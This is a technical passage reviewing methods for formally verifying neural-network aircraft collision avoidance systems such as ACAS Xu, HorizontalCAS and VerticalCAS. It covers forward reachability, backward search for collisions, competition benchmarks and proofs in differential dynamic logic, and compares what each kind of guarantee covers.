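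The analysis of HorizontalCAS, with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, used 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. The reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after $\tau$ reached zero, and the proof guarantees at least 1,046 feet of horizontal separation. But the proof assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the specified rates and that the intruder flies exactly straight, while the design model allows the intruder to turn at up to one degree per second.

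Widening the range of turn rates even slightly made a collision reachable. The researchers then lowered the penalty for alerts and trained new networks, which alert more often. They could prove the new networks safe when every turn rate was allowed to vary by 0.2 degrees per second. An intruder turning that slowly would need half an hour to fly a full circle.

Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove separation in two further cases. In the first, they gave the intruder the same speed as the ownship, and the reachable set grew until it contained a collision. They note that the method cannot guarantee safety if the intruder can maneuver at least as well as the ownship, because the model then allows the intruder to chase the ownship. In the second, they allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the range, or 500 feet for an intruder 10,000 feet away. ReluVal took about 100 times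 longer, and in many cells the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right whatever the previous advisory, so the program could not rule out endless reversals. They suggest the same remedy as for pilot delay, but report no proof with it.

They also tested how close an intruder can be when the system first responds to it. In the successful case, intruders could start anywhere outside a circle that reached 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it. When the circle reached only 10,000 feet ahead, the program could not rule out a collision.

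### When the proof fails

Rounding to whole cells adds unreachable states to the set. In the worked example, the descent advisory leads to a relative altitude of at least 204.1 feet, but the program marks the whole cell from 200 to 210 feet. For the next second, it starts from the whole cell, including altitudes below 204.1 feet that the descent could not have reached. It also assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. These errors accumulate over dozens of seconds and can add a collision that no real aircraft could reach, so a failed proof does not show that a collision is possible.

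*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* describes a failure of this kind. Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to 50 networks trained on an early version of ACAS sXu, the member of the family for small drones. The result was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million smaller cells and the same networks and dynamics model, they proved a separation of at least 1,000 feet.

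The starting set contained every horizontal position and relative heading 100 seconds before the loss of vertical separation. The ownship flew at a constant 186 feet per second and the intruder at a constant 142. Irfan and colleagues also analysed the original lookup table, and repeated both analyses for encounters that begin at the same altitude with the intruder at maximum range. The table below gives the horizontal separation, in feet, that they could prove. The proof rules out a near mid-air collision only if the figure is at least 500.

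| Variation in turn rates (degrees per second) | Networks, all starts | Lookup table, all starts | Networks, same altitude | Lookup table, same altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

The networks have the larger figure in most rows, but this doesn't prove that they keep aircraft further apart than the lookup table does. Each figure is a lower bound, and the lookup table's bound may be looser.

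Irfan and colleagues also found that these networks were not locally robust at some inputs. In one network, only 67% of the volume they tested was robust. Some wrong advisories evidently do no harm over a whole encounter, because the system issues a new advisory every second and can correct an earlier one.

### Which encounters the ACAS Xu proofs cover

The original ACAS Xu networks are larger and take both speeds as inputs. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed them for an intruder at the same altitude that first appears on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second. The intruder flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second, on any heading that takes it into the circle. They divided these starting states into 198,764 boxes, and split a box into smaller ones when the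 proof failed. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The figure was around 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, and at least 85% for those approaching from other directions.

No network could have reached 100% from this starting set. If the intruder appears straight ahead and flies directly at the ownship, the aircraft meet after about six seconds. In this model the first advisory takes effect after one second, and five seconds of the strongest turn move the ownship only about 485 feet sideways, short of the required 500. Some of the unproved 9.7% therefore lead to real near mid-air collisions, while others may be unproved only because of the over-approximation. Clavière and colleagues leave a search for actual collisions to future work. They suggest using the map of proved states in flight to switch the aircraft to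 a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

They also criticise Julian and Kochenderfer for checking separation only once per second, since a collision could occur between two checks. The HorizontalCAS result has enough margin to allow for this. The aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second and are never more than half a second from a check, so the separation cannot fall more than 193 feet below the proved 1,046. The VerticalCAS result at $\delta = 5$ is less secure, because its margin is only one foot and the separation could dip by up to 2.3 feet between checks under the strongest acceleration in the model. At $\delta = 4$ the margin is 13 feet, which is enough.

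Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues started the aircraft much further apart in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. They defined ten benchmarks, each with two aircraft at the same altitude on a collision course. In most of them the intruder starts 43,736 feet away. The scenarios include a head-on approach, a tail chase in each direction, and approaches from either side. Each benchmark fixes the speeds and initial headings and varies only the ownship's initial position. The intruder flies straight. Because $\tau$ is always zero, the benchmarks use only five of the 45 networks.

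Their program nnenum proved all ten scenarios safe for ownship positions within 5,000 feet of the central point in one direction and 200 feet in the other. A second program, NNV, at first covered only positions within 100 feet of that point. In the extended version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, both programs proved all ten scenarios safe for the larger area. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per scenario and NNV took 39 hours.

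In two scenarios, the programs computed different advisories at one step, apparently because of small numerical differences in how they modelled the aircraft. In simulations of the scenario where the intruder chases the ownship from behind, the ownship's sideways position differed between the programs by 243 feet on average. The ownship stayed well clear of the intruder in both programs, so the conclusion was the same, but a difference this large would matter in a scenario with a narrow margin.

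Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the ten benchmarks are not meant to cover the whole state space. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed eight harder ones, which vary more of the inputs and start just beyond the range at which the networks become active. The hardest, T8, allows every initial heading and every speed in the networks' range, although the intruder still flies straight and the sensors and pilot are perfect. Sheikhi and Bak judged that existing tools could not verify T8 in full. Their random simulations of T8 found a few collisions, so no sound method could prove it safe as specified.

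### Closed-loop verification in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has compared programs that verify systems controlled by neural networks since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents this year's results for four programs and 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control, a quadrotor and a version of VerticalCAS.

The VerticalCAS benchmark is much narrower than the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of four rates. The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet for only the next ten seconds, but for every acceleration the pilot might choose. Since the programs cannot handle all those choices efficiently, they use either the middle acceleration each time or the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

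| Initial descent rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration toward the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Each verdict took less than half a second, and programs that attempted the same case reached the same verdict. The benchmark covers the period from 25 to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An ownship that comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude in that time counts as a violation, but it is still far away horizontally, so the violation is not a near mid-air collision.

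The networks in the competition are still small, with at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. Open-loop programs can handle some that are far larger. The competition problems are hard because the network runs repeatedly, and the errors in each step feed into the next. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulated flights looked stable, but the reachable set computed by the program CORA grew so large that CORA could prove nothing. No program has proved this benchmark for its full starting set. Most programs also failed on a benchmark that involves balancing a pole on a cart, because the controller acts 50 times per second. CORA succeeded only after shrinking every dimension of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

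Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, with some large gains in speed. The program JuliaReach took 14 minutes on a double-pendulum benchmark, down from 40.

Four programs reached opposite results on a single-pendulum benchmark, depending on how they modelled the controller's timing. Three modelled a network that updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that the pendulum reaches the required range of angles in time. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously. Using the same network and pendulum, it found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late.

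## Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran search backward from collisions, which lets them tell a real collision from one that the over-approximation adds. Forward analysis cannot make this distinction. They start from every state that counts as a near mid-air collision and compute which states could have led there one second earlier. They repeat this until they reach a state in which an encounter could begin, or until no earlier states remain. If they reach such a starting state, they run the original networks from it to see whether the aircraft collide.

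Researchers have studied backward analysis of neural controllers much less than forward analysis. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of tracing sets of states backward through a network. Each input has only one output, but many scattered regions of inputs can share that output, and a backward analysis has to find them all. Akinwande and colleagues approximate these regions. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by rounding the state before the network receives it, so they only have to run the network forward.

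### Rounding the network's inputs

The rounding idea comes from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021). They round each input to the nearest point on a fixed grid before the network runs. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a program can check an open-loop property by running the network on all of them. They tried this with networks trained on a table similar to that of ACAS Xu, with 860,672 grid points. Running the larger network on every point took 0.87 seconds, while ReluVal took 171 seconds to check a single property. Rounding made the network about 2% slower in use.

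The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two more inputs with 41 values each would raise it from 860,672 to 1.4 billion. Sheikhi and Bak therefore warn that rounding may not suit controllers with more inputs. In *CAREER*, a poster for a research project on the method, Bak (2024) limits the project's goal to controllers "with small numbers of inputs".

Bak and Tran extend the idea to closed-loop properties. They round the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, and compute the network's inputs from the rounded values, but they don't round the aircraft's motion. At a fixed turn rate, one second of flight rotates the ownship's velocity by a known angle and shifts its position by an amount proportional to its speed. This calculation is linear in position and velocity, so the program can run it backward exactly.

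### One second back at a time

Only the relative position of the aircraft matters, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, at the moment of collision. They divide all possible collision states into small pieces, each with its own previous advisory. For each piece the search has five steps:

1. Run both aircraft backward for one second, with the ownship following the previous advisory.
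2. Find every grid cell that overlaps the resulting set of states.
3. In each of these cells, run the five networks that could have been in use, one for each earlier advisory. Keep the cell for a network only if that network outputs the advisory the ownship followed in step 1.
4. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, stop, because an encounter could begin there.
5. Otherwise return to step 1 with the remaining states and the earlier advisory that goes with each.

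Ignoring rounding, the last seconds of one collision that Bak and Tran found show how the backward search works. The aircraft are 254 feet apart and the ownship is in a strong right turn. One second earlier, they were 1,299 feet apart. In that earlier state, the network used when the previous advisory was weak right outputs strong right, so the state is a possible predecessor. The ownship must then have been in a weak right turn during the second before that state.

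| Seconds before the collision | Distance (feet) | Previous advisory | Advisory issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,299 | weak right | strong right |
| 2 | 2,359 | weak right | weak right |
| 3 | 3,418 | strong right | weak right |
| 4 | 4,473 | strong right | strong right |

After 61 such steps, the aircraft are 61,462 feet apart. The system is not active at that distance, so an encounter could begin there.

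Bak and Tran first used a coarse grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It divides the collision states into four squares of position, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 ranges of intruder speed and 240 ranges of heading. It also separates five previous advisories and two vertical cases, in which the aircraft either stay at the same altitude or approach each other vertically. Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 pieces.

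### What the two theorems guarantee

If the search runs out of earlier states for every piece, the soundness theorem guarantees that no encounter that begins beyond 60,760 feet can end in a near mid-air collision in the rounded system. If one could, its final state would lie in one of the pieces, and the search would find each of its earlier states, back to the beginning.

When the search does find a path, Bak and Tran run the original networks from its start. If the aircraft don't collide, they halve one of the grid steps and search again. By their completeness theorem, this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real collision in the original one. The main idea is that starting states very close together usually lead to the same sequence of advisories. If a small ball of starting states all lead to collisions through the same sequence, their final states fill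 a region with some volume. A fine enough grid has a piece entirely inside that region, and any path found by searching backward from that piece ends in a real collision.

This is weaker than completeness as defined earlier, because the process never proves the original system safe. It can end by proving the rounded system safe even though the original still has collisions. Bak and Tran also note that a search could in theory go back forever without reaching a possible beginning, although none did in practice.

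### Four collisions

Bak and Tran searched the networks for which Katz and colleagues had proved most of their single-output properties. They usually found a path to a collision within a minute. The original networks also produced collisions from the same starting states, and the paper describes four of these collisions second by second.

| Case | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Altitudes | Duration (seconds) | Final distance (feet) |
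|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 | 1,113 | same | 58 | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | same | 61 | 254 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | converging | 75 | 498.5 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | same | about 160 | 471 |

In the tail chase, the intruder starts almost directly behind the ownship and flies nearly ten times as fast, on a heading 17 degrees further right. The starting positions and speeds imply that if the ownship flew straight, the intruder would cross behind it and overtake it on the right, coming no closer than about 4,250 feet. But when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. The ownship keeps turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, and ends up in the intruder's path. Bak and Tran call this case "particularly concerning" because the system causes a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

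In the first case, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest training the networks for a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. But the starting positions and speeds suggest that range is not the main problem. Flying straight would have brought the aircraft within about 490 feet of each other, so turning right for a few seconds and then flying straight would have avoided the collision. Instead, the ownship kept turning right for almost a minute, and the later part of the turn undid the separation gained in the earlier part.

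Bak and Tran thought the collision with the fast ownship could also have been avoided if the system had stopped advising a right turn in the last few seconds. When vertical separation runs out, the aircraft are only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit and are already moving apart.

The slow-intruder case may come from the way the networks represent angles. The input θ, the angle to the intruder, runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". When an intruder passes from one side to the other behind the ownship, θ jumps across the whole range, even though the intruder has barely moved relative to the ownship. In this encounter θ goes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees in one second, and the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. The aircraft collide 16 seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause, but they don't test this by retraining the network.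 The jump also occurs in the tail chase, where the advisory stays weak right.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, propose giving networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead. In the slow-intruder case, the sine of θ would have changed only from −0.012 to 0.011, and the cosine hardly at all. They leave testing this to future work, and their evidence that these jumps cause errors is mixed. The horizontal networks, which take angles as inputs, made more errors than the vertical ones, which don't, in their study of different network designs, but fewer in the final systems. The HorizontalCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe avoid the jump in θ because they take distances instead of θ.

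### A proof for a very fast ownship

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for a fast ownship. They succeeded for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and all intruder speeds up to 1,200. For this proof, they used finer steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. At ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system had collisions. They then refined the grid and found the fast-ownship collision in the original system.

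The proof covers only the rounded system. With this grid, rounding can shift the position the network receives by up to 125 feet along each axis. The original network receives the exact position, so it may give a different advisory near a boundary between two advisories. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) therefore objects that such methods analyse "only a surrogate system".

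That objection would no longer apply if the aircraft used the rounding step, because the rounded system would then be the real one. Bak and Tran suggest this could make certification easier and expect only a small loss of performance. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest point in the lookup table worked well, but Bak and Tran use a different grid and report no such tests for it.

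The speeds in the proof also limit its practical value. According to Christensen and colleagues, the published ACAS X standards set a maximum ground speed of 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second. Almost all the speeds the proof covers are above that maximum.

Bak and Tran also leave a gap by checking for collisions only once per second. At the highest speeds in the proof, two aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 2,400 feet per second. They pass through the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could collide between two checks. The search partly makes up for this because it covers all starting distances beyond 60,760 feet. If two aircraft collide halfway between checks, a second pair that starts half a second further along the same paths will collide at a check, provided the system gives both pairs the same advisories, which the proof does not establish.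 Bak and Tran say they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

For aircraft approaching each other vertically, the search checks only the moment when vertical separation runs out. It therefore misses pairs that are still far apart horizontally at that moment but meet a few seconds later, while still at nearly the same altitude. Neither gap casts doubt on the four collisions, because a missing check can only cause the search to overlook collisions.

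### Comparison with the forward proof

Bak and Tran also ran their search at the fixed speeds used in the HorizontalCAS proof. They proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds of elapsed time on a machine with 128 virtual processors, whereas the forward method had taken 227 CPU-hours. If all the processors were busy throughout, the search used about 2.2 CPU-hours, or roughly one hundredth of the forward method's total.

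The systems and the guarantees also differ.

| | Forward proof | Backward proof |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with five layers of 25 units | 45, each with six layers of 50 units |
| System proved safe | the original networks | the networks with rounded inputs |
| Where encounters begin | any position at τ = 80 seconds, or later at the edge of sensing range | more than 60,760 feet away |
| Strong turn (degrees per second) | 3.5 | 3.0 |
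| After vertical separation runs out | analysis continues | analysis ends, unless the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout |
| Separation proved (feet) | 1,046 | 500 |

The backward search handled larger networks with far less computing, but its guarantee is narrower. For example, it doesn't cover an intruder that takes off nearby or that the sensors first detect at close range. Julian and Kochenderfer could also reuse the results of their 227 CPU-hours of computation when they assumed different turn rates, because turn rates don't affect which advisories are possible in each cell.

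### How much "unsafe" means

Bak and Tran call the neural version of ACAS Xu "unsafe" in their paper's title, meaning that at least one collision is possible under their assumptions. Collisions were rare in random simulation, occurring in about 17 of every 1.5 million same-altitude encounters.

The assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance and a straight-flying intruder favour the system. In a proof this would be a weakness, since real intruders turn, but it makes a refutation stronger. A more realistic model would let the intruder turn, but would still let it fly straight, so a collision with a straight-flying intruder would remain possible. In general, if model $M_2$ allows everything that model $M_1$ allows, then

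$$\text{safe under } M_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe under } M_1, \qquad \text{collision under } M_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{collision under } M_2.$$

In simulations by Sheikhi and Bak, the system avoided collisions more reliably when the intruder flew straight. In their broadest test, with both aircraft at the same altitude, 0.0008% of encounters ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 0.04% to 0.06% when it held a constant turn.

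The argument works only if the realistic model includes the ideal behaviour as a special case. It does include straight flight and, at least for a moment, an error-free sensor. It doesn't include the ideal turns, because no real aircraft can instantly reach a turn rate of three degrees per second. In ACAS Xu, the averaging of scores and the online costs could also change some advisories. A real aircraft might therefore avoid some of the published collisions, especially the one that violated the limit by only 1.5 feet. The tail chase is stronger evidence of a fault, because the system's turns removed thousands of feet of separation.

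In three of the four cases, the intruder also flies faster than the 600-knot limit in the standards; only the slow-intruder collision is within it. Bak and Tran took their speed ranges from the networks' training, so the prototype was supposed to handle the three faster encounters, but a system built to the later standards would not have to.

It is also unclear whether neural compression caused the collisions. If the original lookup table gives the same advisories in these encounters, an aircraft using the table would collide too. Checking this requires the table, and the developers told Jia and Rinard that they could not share the training data for regulatory reasons.

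Christensen and colleagues describe a way to remove compression errors from HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They run each network on every grid point of its table and store the table's advisory wherever the network's differs. In use, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, checks for a stored correction, and runs the network if there is none. It therefore gives the table's advisory at every grid point. Between grid points, which are nine degrees apart in angle in HorizontalCAS, the original system would interpolate instead of rounding. The method would not prevent collisions caused by the table itself.

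## Proofs without a time limit

Forward and backward analysis both start from one trained set of networks. In another approach, researchers first prove which advisories are safe in which states, using formulas that hold for any speed, and then check that the controller issues only those advisories. The safe region of an advisory is the set of states from which following it is certain to avoid a near mid-air collision.

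*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) derived safe regions for ACAS Xa, the version for large airliners. The researchers worked closely with the system's developers and used the real table of scores.

### The safe region of a climb advisory

One advisory is "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", which is 25 feet per second. Jeannin and colleagues assume that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder's vertical speed is constant. They also assume that the pilot accelerates upward at $a = 8.05$ ft/s² (a quarter of gravity) or more until the ownship reaches the advised rate.

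The slowest climb this allows is a parabola followed by a straight line. If the intruder is level and the ownship's climb rate at the start is $v$, its height after $t$ seconds is

$$h(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while } t < (25-v)/a,\\[2pt] 25t - \dfrac{(25-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

A pilot who follows the advisory is always on or above this path. The intruder is therefore safe if it is more than 100 feet below the path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. An intruder above the path is not guaranteed to be safe, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum.

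Suppose the ownship is level and the intruder is 8,000 feet ahead, with the gap closing at 500 feet per second. The aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally after 15 seconds. By then the ownship has climbed 336 feet, 39 on the parabola in the first 3.1 seconds and 297 on the straight line. The intruder is in the safe region if it starts less than 236 feet above the ownship. If it starts 200 feet above, for instance, "climb" is safe even though the ownship passes through the intruder's altitude.

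The limit depends heavily on how the ownship is moving and how quickly the pilot reacts:

| Ownship at the start | Pilot's response | Highest safe intruder, relative to the ownship (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| level | immediate | 236 above |
| descending at 1,500 feet per minute | immediate | 120 above |
| level | after three seconds | 52 below |

The last figure is so low because the model lets the pilot do the wrong thing during the delay, such as accelerating downward at a third of gravity.

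### Why the proof covers all future time

Jeannin and colleagues state their theorem in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. In outline, the theorem is

$$\text{safe start} \;\rightarrow\; [\,(\text{advisory};\ \text{pilot};\ \text{motion})^*\,]\ \text{no near mid-air collision}.$$

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means that the three steps can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to their equations of motion for any length of time.

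The proof uses induction on an invariant, a condition that stays true from round to round. Jeannin and colleagues show that the invariant holds at the start, that one more round cannot make it false, and that it rules out a near mid-air collision. The proof therefore covers any number of rounds. The forward analysis of VerticalCAS also covered all future time, but only because its reachable set happened to stop changing. The induction also covers the moments between one-second checks, because it treats motion as continuous.

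A theorem prover called KeYmaera checks every step. The researchers wrote each safe region in two forms and proved in KeYmaera that they are equivalent. One form states a condition that must hold at every moment $t$ and is easier to prove things about. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly.

### 648 billion points of the ACAS X table

The table gives scores at separate grid points. Each point combines the relative horizontal motion (187 by 37 values), the distance (101), the vertical speeds of both aircraft (25 each), the altitude difference (45) and the status of the current advisory (33):

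$$187 \times 37 \times 101 \times 25 \times 25 \times 45 \times 33 = 648{,}591{,}384{,}375.$$

Jeannin and colleagues checked every point. Each check needed only a little arithmetic and no flight simulation, because a safe region already accounts for everything that can happen later.

| | Pilot responds after three seconds | Pilot responds immediately |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory is safe, or no advisory would be | 97.7% | 97.6% |
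| The advisory is not provably safe, but another one is | 2.3% (15.2 billion points) | 2.4% (15.6 billion points) |

This doesn't mean the table is 97.7% safe, because the first row includes points where a collision may be unavoidable, and the paper doesn't give their number. The slower pilot probably has slightly fewer counterexamples because, with a three-second delay, some states no longer have any safe advisory and so move from the second row to the first. The percentages aren't probabilities either, since the grid is finer where the aircraft are close in altitude and doesn't account for how often each state occurs in flight.

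One counterexample exposed a fault in the system's timing. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward an intruder 1,200 feet above, which is descending at the same rate. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally, and that gap is closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, and the ownship would be about 740 feet higher by the time they came within 500 feet horizontally. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and about 20 seconds after the advisory they are less than 100 feet apart vertically. The researchers traced this mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when horizontal separation would end, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

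Other counterexamples are much less alarming. In one, the table gives no advisory for an intruder 1,000 feet above and descending. If the pilot then climbs for a second before the system advises a descent, the aircraft end up 99.84 feet apart vertically and 484 feet horizontally, which barely counts as a near mid-air collision.

Jeannin and colleagues also point out several limits of their model:

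- Both aircraft fly straight, the sensors are perfect, and the intruder has no collision-avoidance system of its own.
- An advisory counts as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever. In many of the counterexamples, ACAS X would have corrected its advisory later.
- The check leaves out the online costs that ACAS X adds to the table's scores.
- It covers only the grid points, while in flight the system interpolates between them.

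Interpolation can produce an advisory that does not have the highest score at any of the surrounding points. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 8 and 0 at one point and 0, 8 and 10 at the next. Halfway between the points, the scores are 5, 8 and 5, so the system issues B. Checking only A at the first point and C at the second would leave B unchecked.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, dealt with the second limit by defining a weaker condition, "safeable". An advisory is safeable if it is already safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. To check this, they calculated the highest and lowest positions the ownship could reach before the next advisory, then tested whether the strongest available climb or descent would still avoid the intruder. This condition suits advisories such as "do not climb", which the system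 often issues first and strengthens if the threat grows.

### From a safe region to a question about a network

A network has no grid points, so it has to be checked over whole regions of inputs. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues did this for nine VerticalCAS networks, each with six layers of 45 units, in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They looked for states in which a network issues an advisory that is not safeable even though a safeable one exists. Reluplex accepts only straight boundaries, so they replaced the parabolic boundaries with line segments and split the problem into 42,032 small queries. Reluplex found counterexamples to 3,957 of them (about 9%). Most involved "clear of conflict", and those following that advisory were most common about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The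 line segments slightly enlarge the unsafe region, so some of the counterexamples may lie just outside the true one.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer generalised the idea in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, takes any controller rule already proved safe in differential dynamic logic and derives a question for a network verifier. They illustrate it with a car following another car. If the gap is $p$, the closing speed is $s$ and the strongest braking is $B$, the car can still avoid a crash as long as

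$$p \ge \frac{s^2}{2B}.$$

This condition is the invariant. The controller acts at least every $T$ seconds, so it may let the car coast only if the condition will still hold $T$ seconds later, with $p - Ts$ in place of $p$. In the paper's units, $B = 100$ and $T = 0.1$. At a closing speed of 40, the car needs a gap of 8 to stop. It may coast at a gap of 13, since 9 will be left at the next decision, but it must brake at a gap of 10 because coasting would leave only 6.

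The verifier then searches for a gap and a closing speed that satisfy the invariant but for which the network outputs an action that the rule forbids. This search checks only an open-loop property, but if no such input exists, the earlier proof covers every action the network outputs, and the guarantee for all future time applies to the network as well. There is no such proof for properties φ1 to φ10 of the ACAS Xu networks, so verifying them establishes little about collisions.

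One network that Teuber and colleagues trained for this task output unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. After retraining it twice, with more of the practice runs starting in the unsafe regions, they could prove it safe except at very small gaps, where a separate emergency brake could take over.

They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, yet verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare in the simulation's random wind that none occurred during the test flights.

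For aircraft, the boundaries are curved and the conditions have many alternatives. Listing every combination could produce up to 39 trillion queries for a single VerticalCAS network. A second algorithm, Mosaic, reduces this to about 19,000 by dividing the inputs into pieces that don't overlap. Mosaic first replaces the curves with straight lines. When it finds a possible counterexample, it takes the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks it against the exact curves. This makes the method complete as well as sound.

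### VerticalCAS with a level intruder

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to VerticalCAS networks for an intruder in level flight, using the safe regions from the 2016 paper. They covered altitude differences up to 8,000 feet, ownship vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times from 40 to 6 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, and they analysed eight of the nine.

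| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
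| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

The six unsafe networks have 113,874 counterexample regions between them. Each is a region of inputs in which the network is linear and at least one input leads to an unsafe advisory. The count therefore depends on how finely the ReLUs divide the input space, and it doesn't measure how much of that space is unsafe or how often a collision would happen.

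The two "safe" results also exclude "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the counterexamples in the 2019 study, and cover only the next advisory. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, the advisory after that comes from the "descend" network, which is one of the six unsafe ones. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, even a partial search found counterexamples for both "safe" networks.

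### Why two analyses of VerticalCAS disagree

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer proved by forward reachability that VerticalCAS networks avoid every near mid-air collision with a level intruder. This doesn't contradict the VerSAILLE result, because the networks in the forward proof have 125 hidden units each, while those in the VerSAILLE analysis have 270. Teuber and colleagues, however, write as if there were a single VerticalCAS implementation that others had proved safe in some cases and unsafe in others.

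The questions differ as well:

| | Forward proof | VerSAILLE |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | five of 25 units | six of 45 units |
| Starting states | 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, or later at the largest altitude differences | any time from 40 to 6 seconds before, if a collision is still avoidable |
| Previous advisory | after the start, only what the networks could have issued on the way | each of eight, taken as given |
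| Later advisories | can correct earlier ones | ignored, since each advisory must be safe if followed forever |
| Pilot's acceleration after "climb" | 12.2 ft/s², give or take up to 5 | at least 8.05 ft/s², with no upper limit |
| "Clear of conflict" | included | ignored |

VerSAILLE and the forward analysis could reach opposite verdicts solely because they consider different starting states. Suppose the ownship is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and, six seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the network issues an advisory to descend at that rate. At the minimum acceleration for a strengthened advisory, a third of gravity, the ownship ends up only 34 feet below where it was. That is too little to avoid an intruder at the same altitude, but continuing to climb would have gained 150 feet. One of the published counterexamples is a reversal of this kind that leads to a near mid-air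 collision six seconds later. In VerSAILLE, such a reversal counts against the network however the aircraft got into that position. In the forward analysis, it counts only if the networks' own advisories, starting 40 seconds out, could have led there.

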